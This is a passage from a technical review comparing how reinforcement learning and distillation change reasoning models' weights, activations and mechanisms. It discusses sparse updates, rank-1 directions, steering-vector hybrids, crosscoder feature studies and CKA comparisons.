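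The optimizer has an even larger effect. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues compared AdamW, a common version of Adam, with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The two update rules are, in simplified form:

SGD: new weight = old weight − η · g

AdamW: new weight = old weight − η · m / √v

Here g is the current gradient, η the learning rate, m a running average of recent gradients, and v a running average of their squares. Suppose one weight consistently has a gradient of 0.001 and another a gradient of 0.1. SGD moves the second weight a hundred times as far as the first, while AdamW moves both by about the same amount because dividing by √v cancels the difference in gradient size. AdamW therefore enlarges many small updates that would otherwise be lost to rounding.

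When Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason by distillation, was trained with GRPO, AdamW left 91.3% of weights unchanged and SGD left 99.99% unchanged, by the older tolerance. Their average scores on six benchmarks were almost equal, at 69.5% and 70.0%. Adding the running average m to SGD kept the share of unchanged weights at 99.99%, while adding only the division by √v reduced it to 86.5%. This suggests that the division is the main cause of the difference.

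The same kind of training, with the same rewards, can therefore reach similar accuracy whether it visibly changes about 9% of the weights or 0.01%. Most of the changes under AdamW were evidently not needed for that accuracy. The main results compare the optimizers only with each other, not with the untrained model, so they don't show how much either one improved it. Even so, the number of changed weights looks like a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

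The same study suggests why reinforcement learning might produce sparser changes than supervised fine-tuning even at equal learning rates. Mukherjee and colleagues measured how well each new gradient agreed with the running average of earlier ones. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning. If successive updates have little in common, they partly cancel, so fewer weights move far enough to register. This fits the random-step calculation above, but measuring how much of the difference it explains would require a comparison at matched learning rates.

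### Full rank, but one important direction

Several later papers report that a "rank-1" part of the update accounts for most of the improvement. This need not conflict with the finding that the updates have nearly full rank, because the papers measure different things.

Rank counts every independent direction with a strength above zero, however weak, so a high rank doesn't mean that all the directions matter. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 99.9% sparse and still has full rank. Small scattered changes, including random ones, will usually give an update full rank too.

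Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, start from an earlier finding about the strongest single component of the update. They write the change to a matrix as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each term reads along a direction v, writes along a direction u and has strength σ. The earlier work kept only the first term in each matrix, enlarged it until it was as big as the whole original update, and found almost the same reasoning performance as in the fully trained model.

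The enlargement matters a great deal. Suppose the first component has strength 1 and 400 others each have strength 0.5. The energy of the update, the sum of the squared strengths, is 1 + 400 × 0.25 = 101. The first component is the strongest but has only about 1% of the energy, so it has to become about ten times stronger to match the size of the full update. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, with one clear peak followed by a long tail that contains almost all the energy. They note that the first component would have too little effect without enlargement.

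The result is therefore closer to a steering experiment than to a description of the trained model. A large change along one direction in each weight matrix is enough to improve reasoning, but training changes the weights much less along that direction and also changes them in many other ways. The rank-1 adapter that Ward, Riechers and Shai trained on R1's traces has the same mathematical form, but it was produced by distillation.

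The other components also have effects. When Ye and colleagues kept only the enlarged first component of a 32B model trained by reinforcement learning, its instruction-following score fell from 53.4% to 46.7% and its score on a safety benchmark from 86.6% to 82.2%. They conclude that the remaining components preserve the model's other abilities. But the enlargement could also have caused these drops, because it pushes the model much further along one direction than training did.

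Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, use "rank-1" in another sense. They trained three Qwen base models with GRPO for 500 steps, saved every checkpoint, and asked whether each matrix kept moving in the same direction over time:

W at step t ≈ W at the start + c(t) · D

D is a fixed matrix of changes, and c(t) is a single number that grows during training. D can have full rank. For example, if D is (1, 0; 0, 1) and c(t) takes the values 1, 2 and 3, every update has full rank, yet the whole path lies on one line. Such a rank-1 path is compatible with the full-rank updates that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

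In all three models, replacing the real path with this approximation kept nearly all the improvement on the MATH benchmark. For most matrices, c(t) also grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. Wei and colleagues could therefore estimate D from the first 15–20% of training and calculate later checkpoints without training them:

| Model | Before training | Full training | Calculated from early steps |
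|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

These models had only reinforcement learning after pretraining, so the result is direct evidence about what reinforcement learning does. It suggests that later training mostly continues changes that began early. But much of the improvement also came early. In the smallest model, the calculated checkpoint for step 100 already scored 67.8%. Models tend to learn the expected answer format early in training, so D may partly reflect format.

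Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, found the same regularity in individual weights. They fitted a straight line to each weight's path through a DeepScaleR training run, which continues from a distilled model. More than 70% of weights had an R² above 0.7, where 1 means a perfect line. For supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the values centred on about 0.4. A weight that wandered at random would also average roughly 0.4, so the higher values in the reinforcement learning run indicate a real trend.

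The trend can be steady even though gradients hardly agree from one step to the next, because a small consistent push adds up in proportion to the number of steps, while random movement grows only with its square root. Suppose the consistent part of each step is a twentieth as large as the random part. It would be almost invisible in any one step, but after 400 steps both would have moved the weight equally far, and after more steps the consistent part would have moved it farther. Wang and colleagues likewise argue that noisy rewards cancel out everything except the patterns that successful attempts share most often. The linear trend persisted with SGD, with a higher learning rate, and without earlier supervised fine-tuning.

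The model's outputs also changed steadily. On a fixed set of traces, the log-probabilities of words such as "wait" and "but" rose almost linearly during training, while those of "earlier" and "alternatively" fell. It seems more likely that training gradually strengthened an existing tendency than that it suddenly created a new one. But new circuits could still have formed, because a network's computation is a complicated function of its weights, and weights that move along a straight line can still form a component that did not work before.

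### The same positions, but different changes

Training runs can change many of the same weights without changing them in similar ways. Wu and colleagues compared DeepScaleR with another mathematics model trained by GRPO from the same distilled student, and compared two 7B models that both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In each pair, the cosine similarity between the two models' updates was close to zero in nearly every layer.

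Two runs can change the same weights in different directions. If one run changes four weights by (1, 1, −1, 1) and the other changes them by (1, −1, 1, 1), the positions overlap completely, but the cosine similarity between the changes is zero because the products 1, −1, −1 and 1 sum to zero. Runs from the same model could share positions simply because they start with the same small weights, whose stored values change most easily.

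The overlap between runs is also only moderately greater than chance. For each pair of five reinforcement learning runs on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Zhu and colleagues divided the number of weights that changed in both runs by the number that changed in at least one. In the layer they examined, the average ratio was 0.55–0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37–0.47 by chance. For a typical matrix, with a ratio of 0.58 and a chance level of 0.43, about 73% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in another, compared with about 60% by chance.

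Wu and colleagues interpret the near-zero similarity as a sign that each run finds its own shortcut, but the updates may instead have a small part in common. If each update consists of a shared part with 1% of the energy and unrelated noise with the other 99%, the cosine similarity between two updates will be about 0.01, even if the shared part accounts for most of the improvement. The long tails that Ye and colleagues found make this plausible.

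Merging experiments are weak evidence against that explanation. Averaging the weights of two models keeps any part of the update that they share and reduces unrelated noise, so the merged model should still reason well. But when Wu and colleagues used averaging and several more elaborate methods to merge two 7B models trained by reinforcement learning, accuracy on GSM8K fell below the average of the two original models. The same methods improved a pair of supervised models. The reinforcement learning models may have learned solutions that differ in important ways. However, they came from separate projects, and differences in their prompts or answer formats could also make them hard to merge. Merging models whose training differed only in the random seed would be a better test.

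### What changed weights can reveal about mechanisms

A sparse change to the weights does not imply a small change to the computation. Consider a matrix with 1,536 rows and 1,536 columns, or about 2.4 million weights. Each entry of its output is a sum over one row:

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + …

Changing one weight in each row alters only 0.07% of the matrix but can alter every entry of the output. Every entry of the next layer's input is then different, even if that layer's own weights are the same. Because reinforcement learning changes some weights in nearly every matrix, it can alter almost every activation in the network.

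Many weights can also change without affecting a model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues showed this by rotating the coordinates inside attention heads, which changed most of the weights in the affected matrices but left the outputs the same. Distillation may likewise change many weights with little effect on reasoning, so the change in 97.2% of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's weights is not evidence that distillation rebuilt 97.2% of the model's mechanisms.

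The spread of changes across nearly all the matrices weakens the link that Park and colleagues drew between sparse weight changes and the small number of attention heads that emerged under GRPO. Such widespread changes give no particular reason to expect that only a few heads will take on new roles, so the number of emergent heads has to be judged on its own evidence.

The weight studies map where training made changes and test which weights or directions are enough for high accuracy, but they do not trace a backtracking or verification circuit through the changed weights. To connect weight changes to circuits, researchers could take a model whose verification heads are known, such as Lee and colleagues' CountDown model, and restore those heads' original weights while keeping all the other changes. If the model could no longer recognise a correct solution, the changes inside those heads would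 be necessary for the trained behaviour. Otherwise, the important changes would probably lie in the layers that provide those heads' input or use their output.

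## Whether reinforcement learning and distillation teach different things

One way to test whether reinforcement learning and distillation teach a model different things is to try to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model. This is more direct than counting changed weights, which can't settle the question. If training only taught the model when to use skills it already had, the base model should reason almost as well when something else controls when it uses them.

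In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff and colleagues ran this test on nine pairs of models. It worked well for models trained by reinforcement learning alone and poorly for the R1-Distill models. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use its skills, while distillation also changes the skills.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

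Their method, constructive model diffing, has four steps:

1. The reasoning model answers 12,102 exam questions from many subjects. The researchers average its activations over each sentence and train a sparse autoencoder on the roughly 430,000 averages. The dictionary has only 5 to 15 entries, so each entry acts as a category of sentence. A language model names the categories, for example "Arithmetic Computation" or "Answer Declarations".
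2. The base model reads the reasoning model's traces for about 9,800 other questions. The researchers collect the positions where its most likely next token differs from the token in the trace, and use the reasoning model's activations to assign each position to a category.
3. For each category c, the researchers train a vector V_c, along with a small network that sets its strength α. They add the vector to the base model's residual stream at one layer, so that h′ = h + α(h, c) · V_c, and adjust the vector and the network to make the token from the trace more likely. The base model's own weights stay fixed.
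4. On a new problem, the base model writes the answer while the reasoning model reads along. At tokens where the two models disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the base model receives that category's vector.

Suppose the base model has just written a sum and is about to move on, but the reasoning model would check the sum first. If the reasoning model's activations fall into a checking category, the base model gets the checking vector at that token and has to do the check itself.

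The result is a hybrid model, which Venhoff and colleagues score by how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model it recovers. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B solved 61.1% of problems, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B solved 95.8%, and their hybrid solved 81.8%, recovering 20.7 of 34.7 points, or 60%. In the comparison with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the base model solved 61.0%, the reasoning model 97.5%, and the hybrid 66.4%, recovering 5.4 of 36.5 points, or 15%.

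The table gives the percentage of the gap recovered for all nine pairs. Hendrycks-MATH is a set of 1,000 more problems from the same source as MATH500. The last column shows the percentage of tokens at which the base model received a vector.

| Reasoning model | Base model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH | Steered on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reinforcement learning only** | | | | | |
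| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 83 | 95 | 107 | 6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 71 | 83 | 88 | 5 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | 50 | 49 | 6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 60 | 49 | 12 |
| **Distillation only** | | | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | −3 | 6 | −9 | 12 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | −3 | 1 | −6 | 13 |
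| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 22 | 18 | 15 | 13 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 | 15 | 13 | 23 |
| **Both** | | | | | |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 29 | 14 | 16 | 23 |

On average, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap for Open-Reasoner-Zero and 8% for the R1-Distill models (11% without Hendrycks-MATH). QwQ-32B recovered 20%, close to the larger distilled models. Across the three benchmarks, the Open-Reasoner-Zero hybrids received steering vectors at 5–12% of tokens and the others at 12–29%, so the distilled hybrids gained less even though they were steered more often.

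The averages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the two groups share a base model only at 32B. The difference there is still large, with an average of 68% for Open-Reasoner-Zero and 20% for both R1-Distill and QwQ. Recovery for Open-Reasoner-Zero was also lower on harder problems, averaging about half of the gap for the 7B and 32B models on the two MATH sets. Reinforcement learning evidently gave these models something that the vectors did not reproduce.

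### Which parts of the hybrid matter

Venhoff and colleagues tested the parts of the method on the 1.5B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs. The complete hybrids recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500 together. They then changed one or two parts at a time:

- With randomly chosen categories, recovery fell to 20–28%.
- With random vectors of the same length in place of the trained ones, it fell to −28% for the smaller model and −13% for the larger one.
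- With both random categories and random vectors, so that only the strengths came from training, it was −8% and −1%.
- With the trained vectors added at random positions, it was −8% and 28%.

The improvement therefore depends partly on what the vectors contain, but mostly on when the hybrid applies them. The 32B model still kept more than a third of its improvement when the timing was random, so some of the vectors' effect depends little on timing. These tests were not run on a distilled pair, where they might have shown whether the problem is the vectors' contents or their timing.

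The vectors changed answers as well as tone. On one MATH500 problem, the hybrid of Qwen2.5-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B had to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| for a quadratic that stays between −1 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. It first arrived at 1, described this as an underestimate, then tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1 and got the correct answer, 17. The unsteered base model got the problem wrong.

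### How the conclusion changed between versions

In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, Venhoff and colleagues drew a broader conclusion from tests of four R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B. They described QwQ-32B as trained directly by reinforcement learning. They reported recovering up to 91% of the gap and took this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use its existing skills. But none of the five models had been trained by reinforcement learning alone. The later version adds Open-Reasoner-Zero, lists QwQ-32B as a mixed model, and applies the conclusion about timing only to reinforcement learning.

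The results for the distilled models changed as well. These are the GSM8K scores from the two versions:

| Reasoning model | Unsteered base, 2025 | Gap recovered, 2025 | Unsteered base, 2026 | Hybrid, 2026 | Gap recovered, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.8% | 0% | 74.0% | 73.5% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37.8% | 56% | 45.6% | 44.0% | −3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 90.8% | 65% | 77.3% | 81.7% | 22% |
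| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.6% | 82% | 69.4% | 78.4% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.6% | 58% | 69.7% | 77.9% | 29% |

Some of the high percentages in the first version came from very small gaps. The 82% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was 1.8 points of a 2.2-point gap. The Llama result is harder to dismiss, because steering raised the base model's accuracy by 25.6 points in the first version and lowered it slightly in the second. The models were the same, so the difference must come from the method or the evaluation. One possible cause is a general "bias" vector in the first version, trained on random passages from traces to capture overall style, such as writing in the first person. The second version trains only category vectors and their strengths.

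The unsteered scores also changed. Qwen2.5-32B solved 92.6% of GSM8K problems in the first version but about 69.5% in the second. The second version used a bare question-and-answer prompt to avoid encouraging reasoning. The reasoning models are still told to reason step by step, so part of the gap between their scores and Qwen2.5-32B's may be due to the prompt.

For Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, steering raised the GSM8K score from 69.5% to 95.5%, but most of that rise only brought the base model back to the 92.6% it had scored without steering in the paper's first version. On this benchmark, the vectors may have helped in much the same way as a better prompt would. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the hybrid reached only 78.4%. Since the base model can evidently reach 92.6% by itself, the vectors for the distilled model must have failed to bring out skills that the base model had.

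### Other explanations for the low recovery

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could result from how they optimised the vectors. The GSM8K scores make this a serious possibility, and the categories of the steered positions may help explain the problem. In the hybrid for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 82% of the steered positions on MATH500 belonged to "Problem Restatement" and 17% to "Metacognitive Markers", while numerical computation accounted for less than 1%. The vectors mostly pushed the base model to restate the problem and sound reflective, which is unlikely to solve many problems. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, by contrast, the three most common categories were two kinds of calculation step and "Stepwise Analysis".

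This difference arises because the method trains on tokens that the base model would not have chosen. A model trained on its own attempts still writes much like its base model, so their disagreements are more likely to concern the next step of the solution. An R1-Distill model writes in R1's conversational style, so many of its disagreements with the base model are about wording. A few vectors then have to capture both the style and the mathematics. Style is probably not the whole explanation, though. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on MATH500, the most common category was "Evaluating Expressions", with 41% of steered positions, but recovery was only 15%.

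The length limit may also have put the distilled hybrids at a disadvantage. Every model was limited to 2,048 tokens per problem, and a base model that imitates R1's long-winded style could run out before it reaches an answer. Venhoff and colleagues report that R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 94.0% on MATH500, which is puzzling under this limit. Galichin and colleagues found that its traces on that benchmark average 3,900 tokens, so many should have been cut off. If the limit didn't apply equally to the reasoning models and the hybrids, the gap that the hybrids had to close was inflated.

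The training data also differed, since a quarter of DeepSeek's distillation samples weren't reasoning problems. At the smaller sizes, the base models differed too. Without steering, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 66.5% of MATH500 and Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 39.1%, so the second had more room for easy improvements.

### What a high recovery leaves open

The result for reinforcement learning has a different weakness, because the hybrid needs the reasoning model to run alongside it. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the vectors are too few and too rarely used to pass on answers. This is plausible, because each category has the same vector for every problem, so the vector can't contain the numbers for a particular one. But the reasoning model can still pass on information through when each vector is used. If it detects that the last line is wrong and this activates a checking category, the vector steers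 the base model to check at that point.

Deciding when to check can be the hardest part of checking. Suppose reinforcement learning built a new circuit for detecting arithmetic errors, and the base model could already redo a sum when prompted. The hybrid would recover most of the gap even though training had built a new mechanism, because the reasoning model would detect the errors and the base model would redo the sums. High recovery is therefore evidence that the base model can carry out the steps, but not that it already has the mechanism that chooses between them.

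*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained steering vectors alone can match full reinforcement learning on standard mathematics benchmarks. These vectors are fixed additions to the layers of the original model, so when each reasoning step happens must depend on the model's existing computation. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small adapter learned to copy the output probabilities of a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained with GRPO. The adapter changed only the output matrices of the attention layers and had 0.04% as many parameters as the model. On MATH-500, the base model scored 23.3%, the GRPO model 49.2% and the adapted model 48.2%, so the adapter closed 96% of the gap between the base and GRPO models.

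If such small additions are enough, the model probably already had most of what it needed, including much of what it uses to choose the next step. But the same argument seems to apply to distillation, since a small adapter also recovered most of the gain from training on R1's traces.

### Three results that seem to conflict

Three results about training on R1's traces seem hard to reconcile. Ward, Lin and colleagues found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that triggers backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, so distillation reused something the base model already had. The rank-1 adapter that Ward, Riechers and Shai trained on R1's traces recovered 73–90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. But Venhoff and colleagues' hybrid for the same Llama pair recovered nothing, which they take as a sign that distillation changed the model's skills.

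The two Llama results are consistent. The direction never made the base model backtrack, and the hybrid adds vectors only to the base model. If the base model lacks the later computation that turns a signal of doubt into backtracking, adding the signal will not help, however well it is timed.

A small example shows how an adapter can succeed where a vector fails. Let a be a direction of length 1 that represents doubt, and suppose a later matrix W in the base model ignores it, so that Wa = 0. Steering adds some amount c of this direction to the input h:

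W(h + c·a) = Wh

The output doesn't change, whatever the value of c. Now suppose training adds a rank-1 update that reads a and writes a direction b, which promotes backtracking:

(W + b aᵀ)(h + c·a) = Wh + (a · h + c) b

The same signal now leads to backtracking. The update is tiny and uses an existing direction, but it creates a connection the base model didn't have. One can describe this change as reuse, a small adjustment or a new mechanism.

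The real adapter had such updates in every layer, and each could vary with the current input. The hybrid adds one of a few vectors at a single layer, so it has far fewer ways to supply a missing connection. But training could set those vectors to any direction that made the reasoning model's tokens more likely, not just the doubt direction. It could have produced a different vector that made the base model write "Wait", and accuracy would still not improve if the base model couldn't continue correctly from there.

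The percentages also have different baselines. The adapter started from a model that was already close to the full fine-tune on MATH500, so it gained 7.6 of a possible 8.8 points. The hybrid for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gained 5.4 of a possible 36.5. The absolute gains are similar, although the hybrid started from a much lower score and had easier problems left to solve.

All three results can therefore be true. The reused direction and the small adapter are evidence against the idea that distillation teaches reasoning from scratch. The failed hybrid is consistent with distillation adding connections, but it is weak evidence on its own because the vectors also missed skills that the base model has.

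### One base model trained both ways

A better comparison would start from one base model and train it both ways on the same problems. Published models allow a rough version of this comparison. An appendix to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares four base models with their R1-Distill versions and with versions from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which were trained by reinforcement learning alone. On a set of safety prompts, the activations of the reinforcement learning models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models. For the distilled models, the similarity was 0.79 to 0.96. But the paper warns against drawing conclusions about reinforcement learning in general from models that have barely changed. The prompts also contained no reasoning traces, where a difference would be more likely to appear.

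Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B for one pass over the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers, and the other by distillation, using supervised fine-tuning on correct traces from Qwen3-32B.

Reinforcement learning and distillation both raised mathematics scores, but their effects differed on other tasks. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 26.0% to 77.0% with reinforcement learning and to 68.4% with distillation. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after distillation.

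Shi and colleagues then used crosscoders to compare each trained model with its base model. They scored features as Baek and Tegmark did, where 0.5 means both models share the feature and 1 means only the trained model has it. Most features scored close to 0.5 in every comparison. Distillation also produced many features above 0.8 and some close to 1, while reinforcement learning produced very few. They found the same pattern when they trained one crosscoder on all three models at once, and when they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

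This is the most closely matched comparison of the two methods so far, and it agrees with Venhoff and colleagues that distillation changes the model more. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also suggests that supervised fine-tuning changes more than reinforcement learning does. In that study, 68% of the attention heads in a base model's circuit survived reinforcement learning and 52% survived supervised fine-tuning, but the circuits are so large that chance alone would give about 51% and 46%.

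Two features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the difference to the type of training. Shi and colleagues used the crosscoder loss that Minder and colleagues had criticised, under which a model tends to show more false "new" features the further it moves from its base. The learning rate was also fifty times higher for distillation (5 × 10⁻⁵) than for reinforcement learning (10⁻⁶), which would by itself move the distilled model further.

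Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, showed how much the learning rate can matter. They used only distillation, mainly from 8B Llama teachers into 1B students, and varied the learning rate separately from whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, they fell by 11 to 14 points, whichever model wrote the text. The share of unchanged weights also depended mainly on the learning rate.

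Shi and colleagues used the higher rate for distillation. This doesn't prove that the rate caused their results, because the same rate can affect different models differently. But a distilled model's loss of general ability may come from large steps as much as from imitation.

### Features that appear early or late

To follow the features through training, Shi and colleagues also trained a separate crosscoder for each of five checkpoints and listed the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Under distillation, many features stayed on the list from early in training, whereas under reinforcement learning the lists for neighbouring checkpoints had almost nothing in common until near the end. They conclude that features settle quickly under distillation, while reinforcement learning keeps exploring.

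Noise could produce the same pattern. If almost all the features of a model trained by reinforcement learning score close to 0.5, very small differences determine which 50 rank highest, and the list will change even if the model doesn't. Distilled models have features with much higher scores, so their lists should be more stable. Separately trained crosscoders can also learn different dictionaries, as Shi and colleagues point out.

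In their causal experiment, they looked for features that help reinforcement learning carry over to other subjects. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, they selected the questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right. They found 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model that were consistently more active after training. Setting these features to zero made the trained models get 14–46% of the selected questions wrong. Fixing them at a high value in the base models made those models get 13–56% right.

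The selected questions are all ones that the trained model gets right and the base model gets wrong, so any change in score can only go in the expected direction, down for the trained model and up for the base model. If a disturbance made the base model switch at random to one of the three other options on a four-option question, it would be right a third of the time. Most of the reported improvements are close to or below that level. The largest, 56% on a science benchmark, is harder to explain by chance. The published results include no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect is specific to the features tested.

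### Distillation on the student's own attempts

Reinforcement learning and ordinary distillation differ in who writes the training text and in how detailed the feedback is. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, as in reinforcement learning. The feedback is as detailed as in ordinary distillation, because training moves the student's next-token probabilities at each position towards the teacher's. If this method changed the model as ordinary distillation does, the detailed feedback would be the likely cause, whereas the source of the text would probably matter more if the changes resembled those from reinforcement learning.

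*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined three such runs, each starting from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason by ordinary distillation. Each run had a different teacher: the same 1.5B model after further reinforcement learning, a 7B model trained by both distillation and reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The study used BatchTopK crosscoders, which are less likely to misclassify shared features as exclusive to one model.

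A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation shared by all the models, so it can't directly show which model is using the feature. Yu and colleagues solved this with a "swap readout". Their crosscoder has inputs for the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. To measure one version of the student, they put its activations into both student inputs and left the teacher's input unchanged. Comparing the readings for the two versions shows how the student's use of each feature changed.

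None of the three runs created a feature specific to the trained student. For over 98% of frequently used features, the frequency of activation changed by less than 20%. In the run with the first teacher, the largest changes included features for words that steer a trace. A feature for "Wait" was active 35% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" was active 42% more often. On-policy distillation therefore seems to adjust existing features, much as reinforcement learning did in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. But there was little reason to expect new features, because these students already reasoned at length and training with the third teacher hardly changed the student's output.

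A second experiment is more informative because it used ordinary distillation on a base model. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on traces from a version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with GRPO. They call this supervised stage a warm-up, and it usually comes before on-policy distillation. The fine-tuning created no exclusive features either, and every feature stayed close to 0.5 on Shi and colleagues' scale.

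The warm-up nevertheless changed how the model reasoned. After on-policy distillation, the student averaged 22.0% on three competition benchmarks with the warm-up and 17.6% without it. To test whether the changed use of features explained the gain, Yu and colleagues recorded the warm-up's effect on the features and added it to the activations of the student that had skipped the warm-up. In this test, adding the effect raised accuracy from 18.6% to 21.3%. Subtracting it from the student that had received the warm-up lowered accuracy from 21.9% to 19.2%. Both differences in accuracy were only just statistically significant. When the researchers assigned the same feature changes to the wrong features, the first student did not improve and the second did not get worse.

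Supervised fine-tuning on traces can thus improve reasoning without creating features that a crosscoder detects as new. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and that of Shi and colleagues to the teacher. Their teacher was a small model from the same family that had learned from its own attempts, whereas Shi and colleagues used a separate, much stronger model. The two studies also used different crosscoder designs, which could explain the difference equally well. Running both designs on both pairs of models would help distinguish between these explanations.

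Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, compared how supervised fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning change a model's weights. On Qwen3-8B, the share of weights changed by on-policy distillation fell between the shares for the other two methods. They then restricted each weight matrix to 16 directions taken from early in training. On-policy distillation worked as well as before, while supervised fine-tuning became much worse. However, supervised fine-tuning started from the base model, while on-policy distillation started from a model that had already had supervised training. Supervised fine-tuning therefore had to teach the model to write long traces, and learning to write them may simply require more directions than refining them.

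The teacher's influence would also explain why reinforcement learning and distillation look so different in the DeepSeek family. R1 is a far larger model with its own style, and a small student had to change a great deal to imitate its traces. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning left most weights unchanged when a model learned from its own filtered answers. If distillation from a closely related teacher also preserves the student's features, how much the training text differs from what the student would write may matter more than whether the training uses rewards or imitation.

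## Whether distilled students share their teacher's mechanisms

A student trained on R1's traces learns to write like R1, but the training loss doesn't specify how it should compute the text. It may pick up some of R1's internal mechanisms or produce the same text using different ones. Few researchers have tested this directly, partly because "sharing a mechanism" can mean several things.

### Behaviour, representations and computation

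Two models that both output "Wait" after "7 × 8 = 54" share a behaviour. They also share representations if their activations arrange inputs similarly, for example by placing wrong products close together and far from right ones. They share a causal computation only if corresponding components perform the same function. For example, each model might have one component that recalculates the product and another that compares the result with 54, and disabling the second component would stop the correction in both models.

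A student could instead detect the error without recalculating, because "54" rarely follows "7 × 8" in text. It would write the same "Wait" as the teacher, and a probe could detect the error in both models' activations. The difference would appear only with a product like 7,013 × 86, which the student has probably never seen.

The usual measure of similar representations is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Comparing two models' activations entry by entry would be meaningless, so CKA compares how the models arrange a common set of inputs:

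CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) · tr(LL))

K is a table of how similar each pair of inputs is in the first model, after centring, and L is the same table for the second model. The trace of their product, written tr, is the sum of the products of matching entries. CKA is 1 when the two models arrange the inputs identically and close to 0 when their arrangements are unrelated. If each activation were a single number, CKA would be the square of the ordinary correlation.

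Similar representations don't guarantee the same computation. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) compared GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, with DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student trained to match GPT-2's output probabilities. Neither is a reasoning model. Their representations were similar, with an average CKA of 0.92 between matched layers. But on a task that required naming which of two people in a sentence received an object, GPT-2 was right 94.8% of the time and the student 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. Nineteen of the attention heads in GPT-2's known circuit for this task are in layers that the student lacks.

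On another task, the models had to complete a date range with a later year. The student gave later years 88% as much probability as GPT-2 did. GPT-2 has a head in layer 9 that compares years, and a head in the student's layer 4 had almost the same attention pattern (correlation 0.945). Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that distillation moved the mechanism to an earlier layer. But DistilGPT-2 began as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2, and both heads have index 1 in their layers, so the student may have kept a head copied from GPT-2.

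### Why R1 is hard to compare with its students

R1's distilled students started from Qwen and Llama models and inherited none of R1's weights. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, while the students are dense models, which use all their weights for every token. A weight, attention head or dictionary feature in R1 therefore can't be matched to one in a student by its index.

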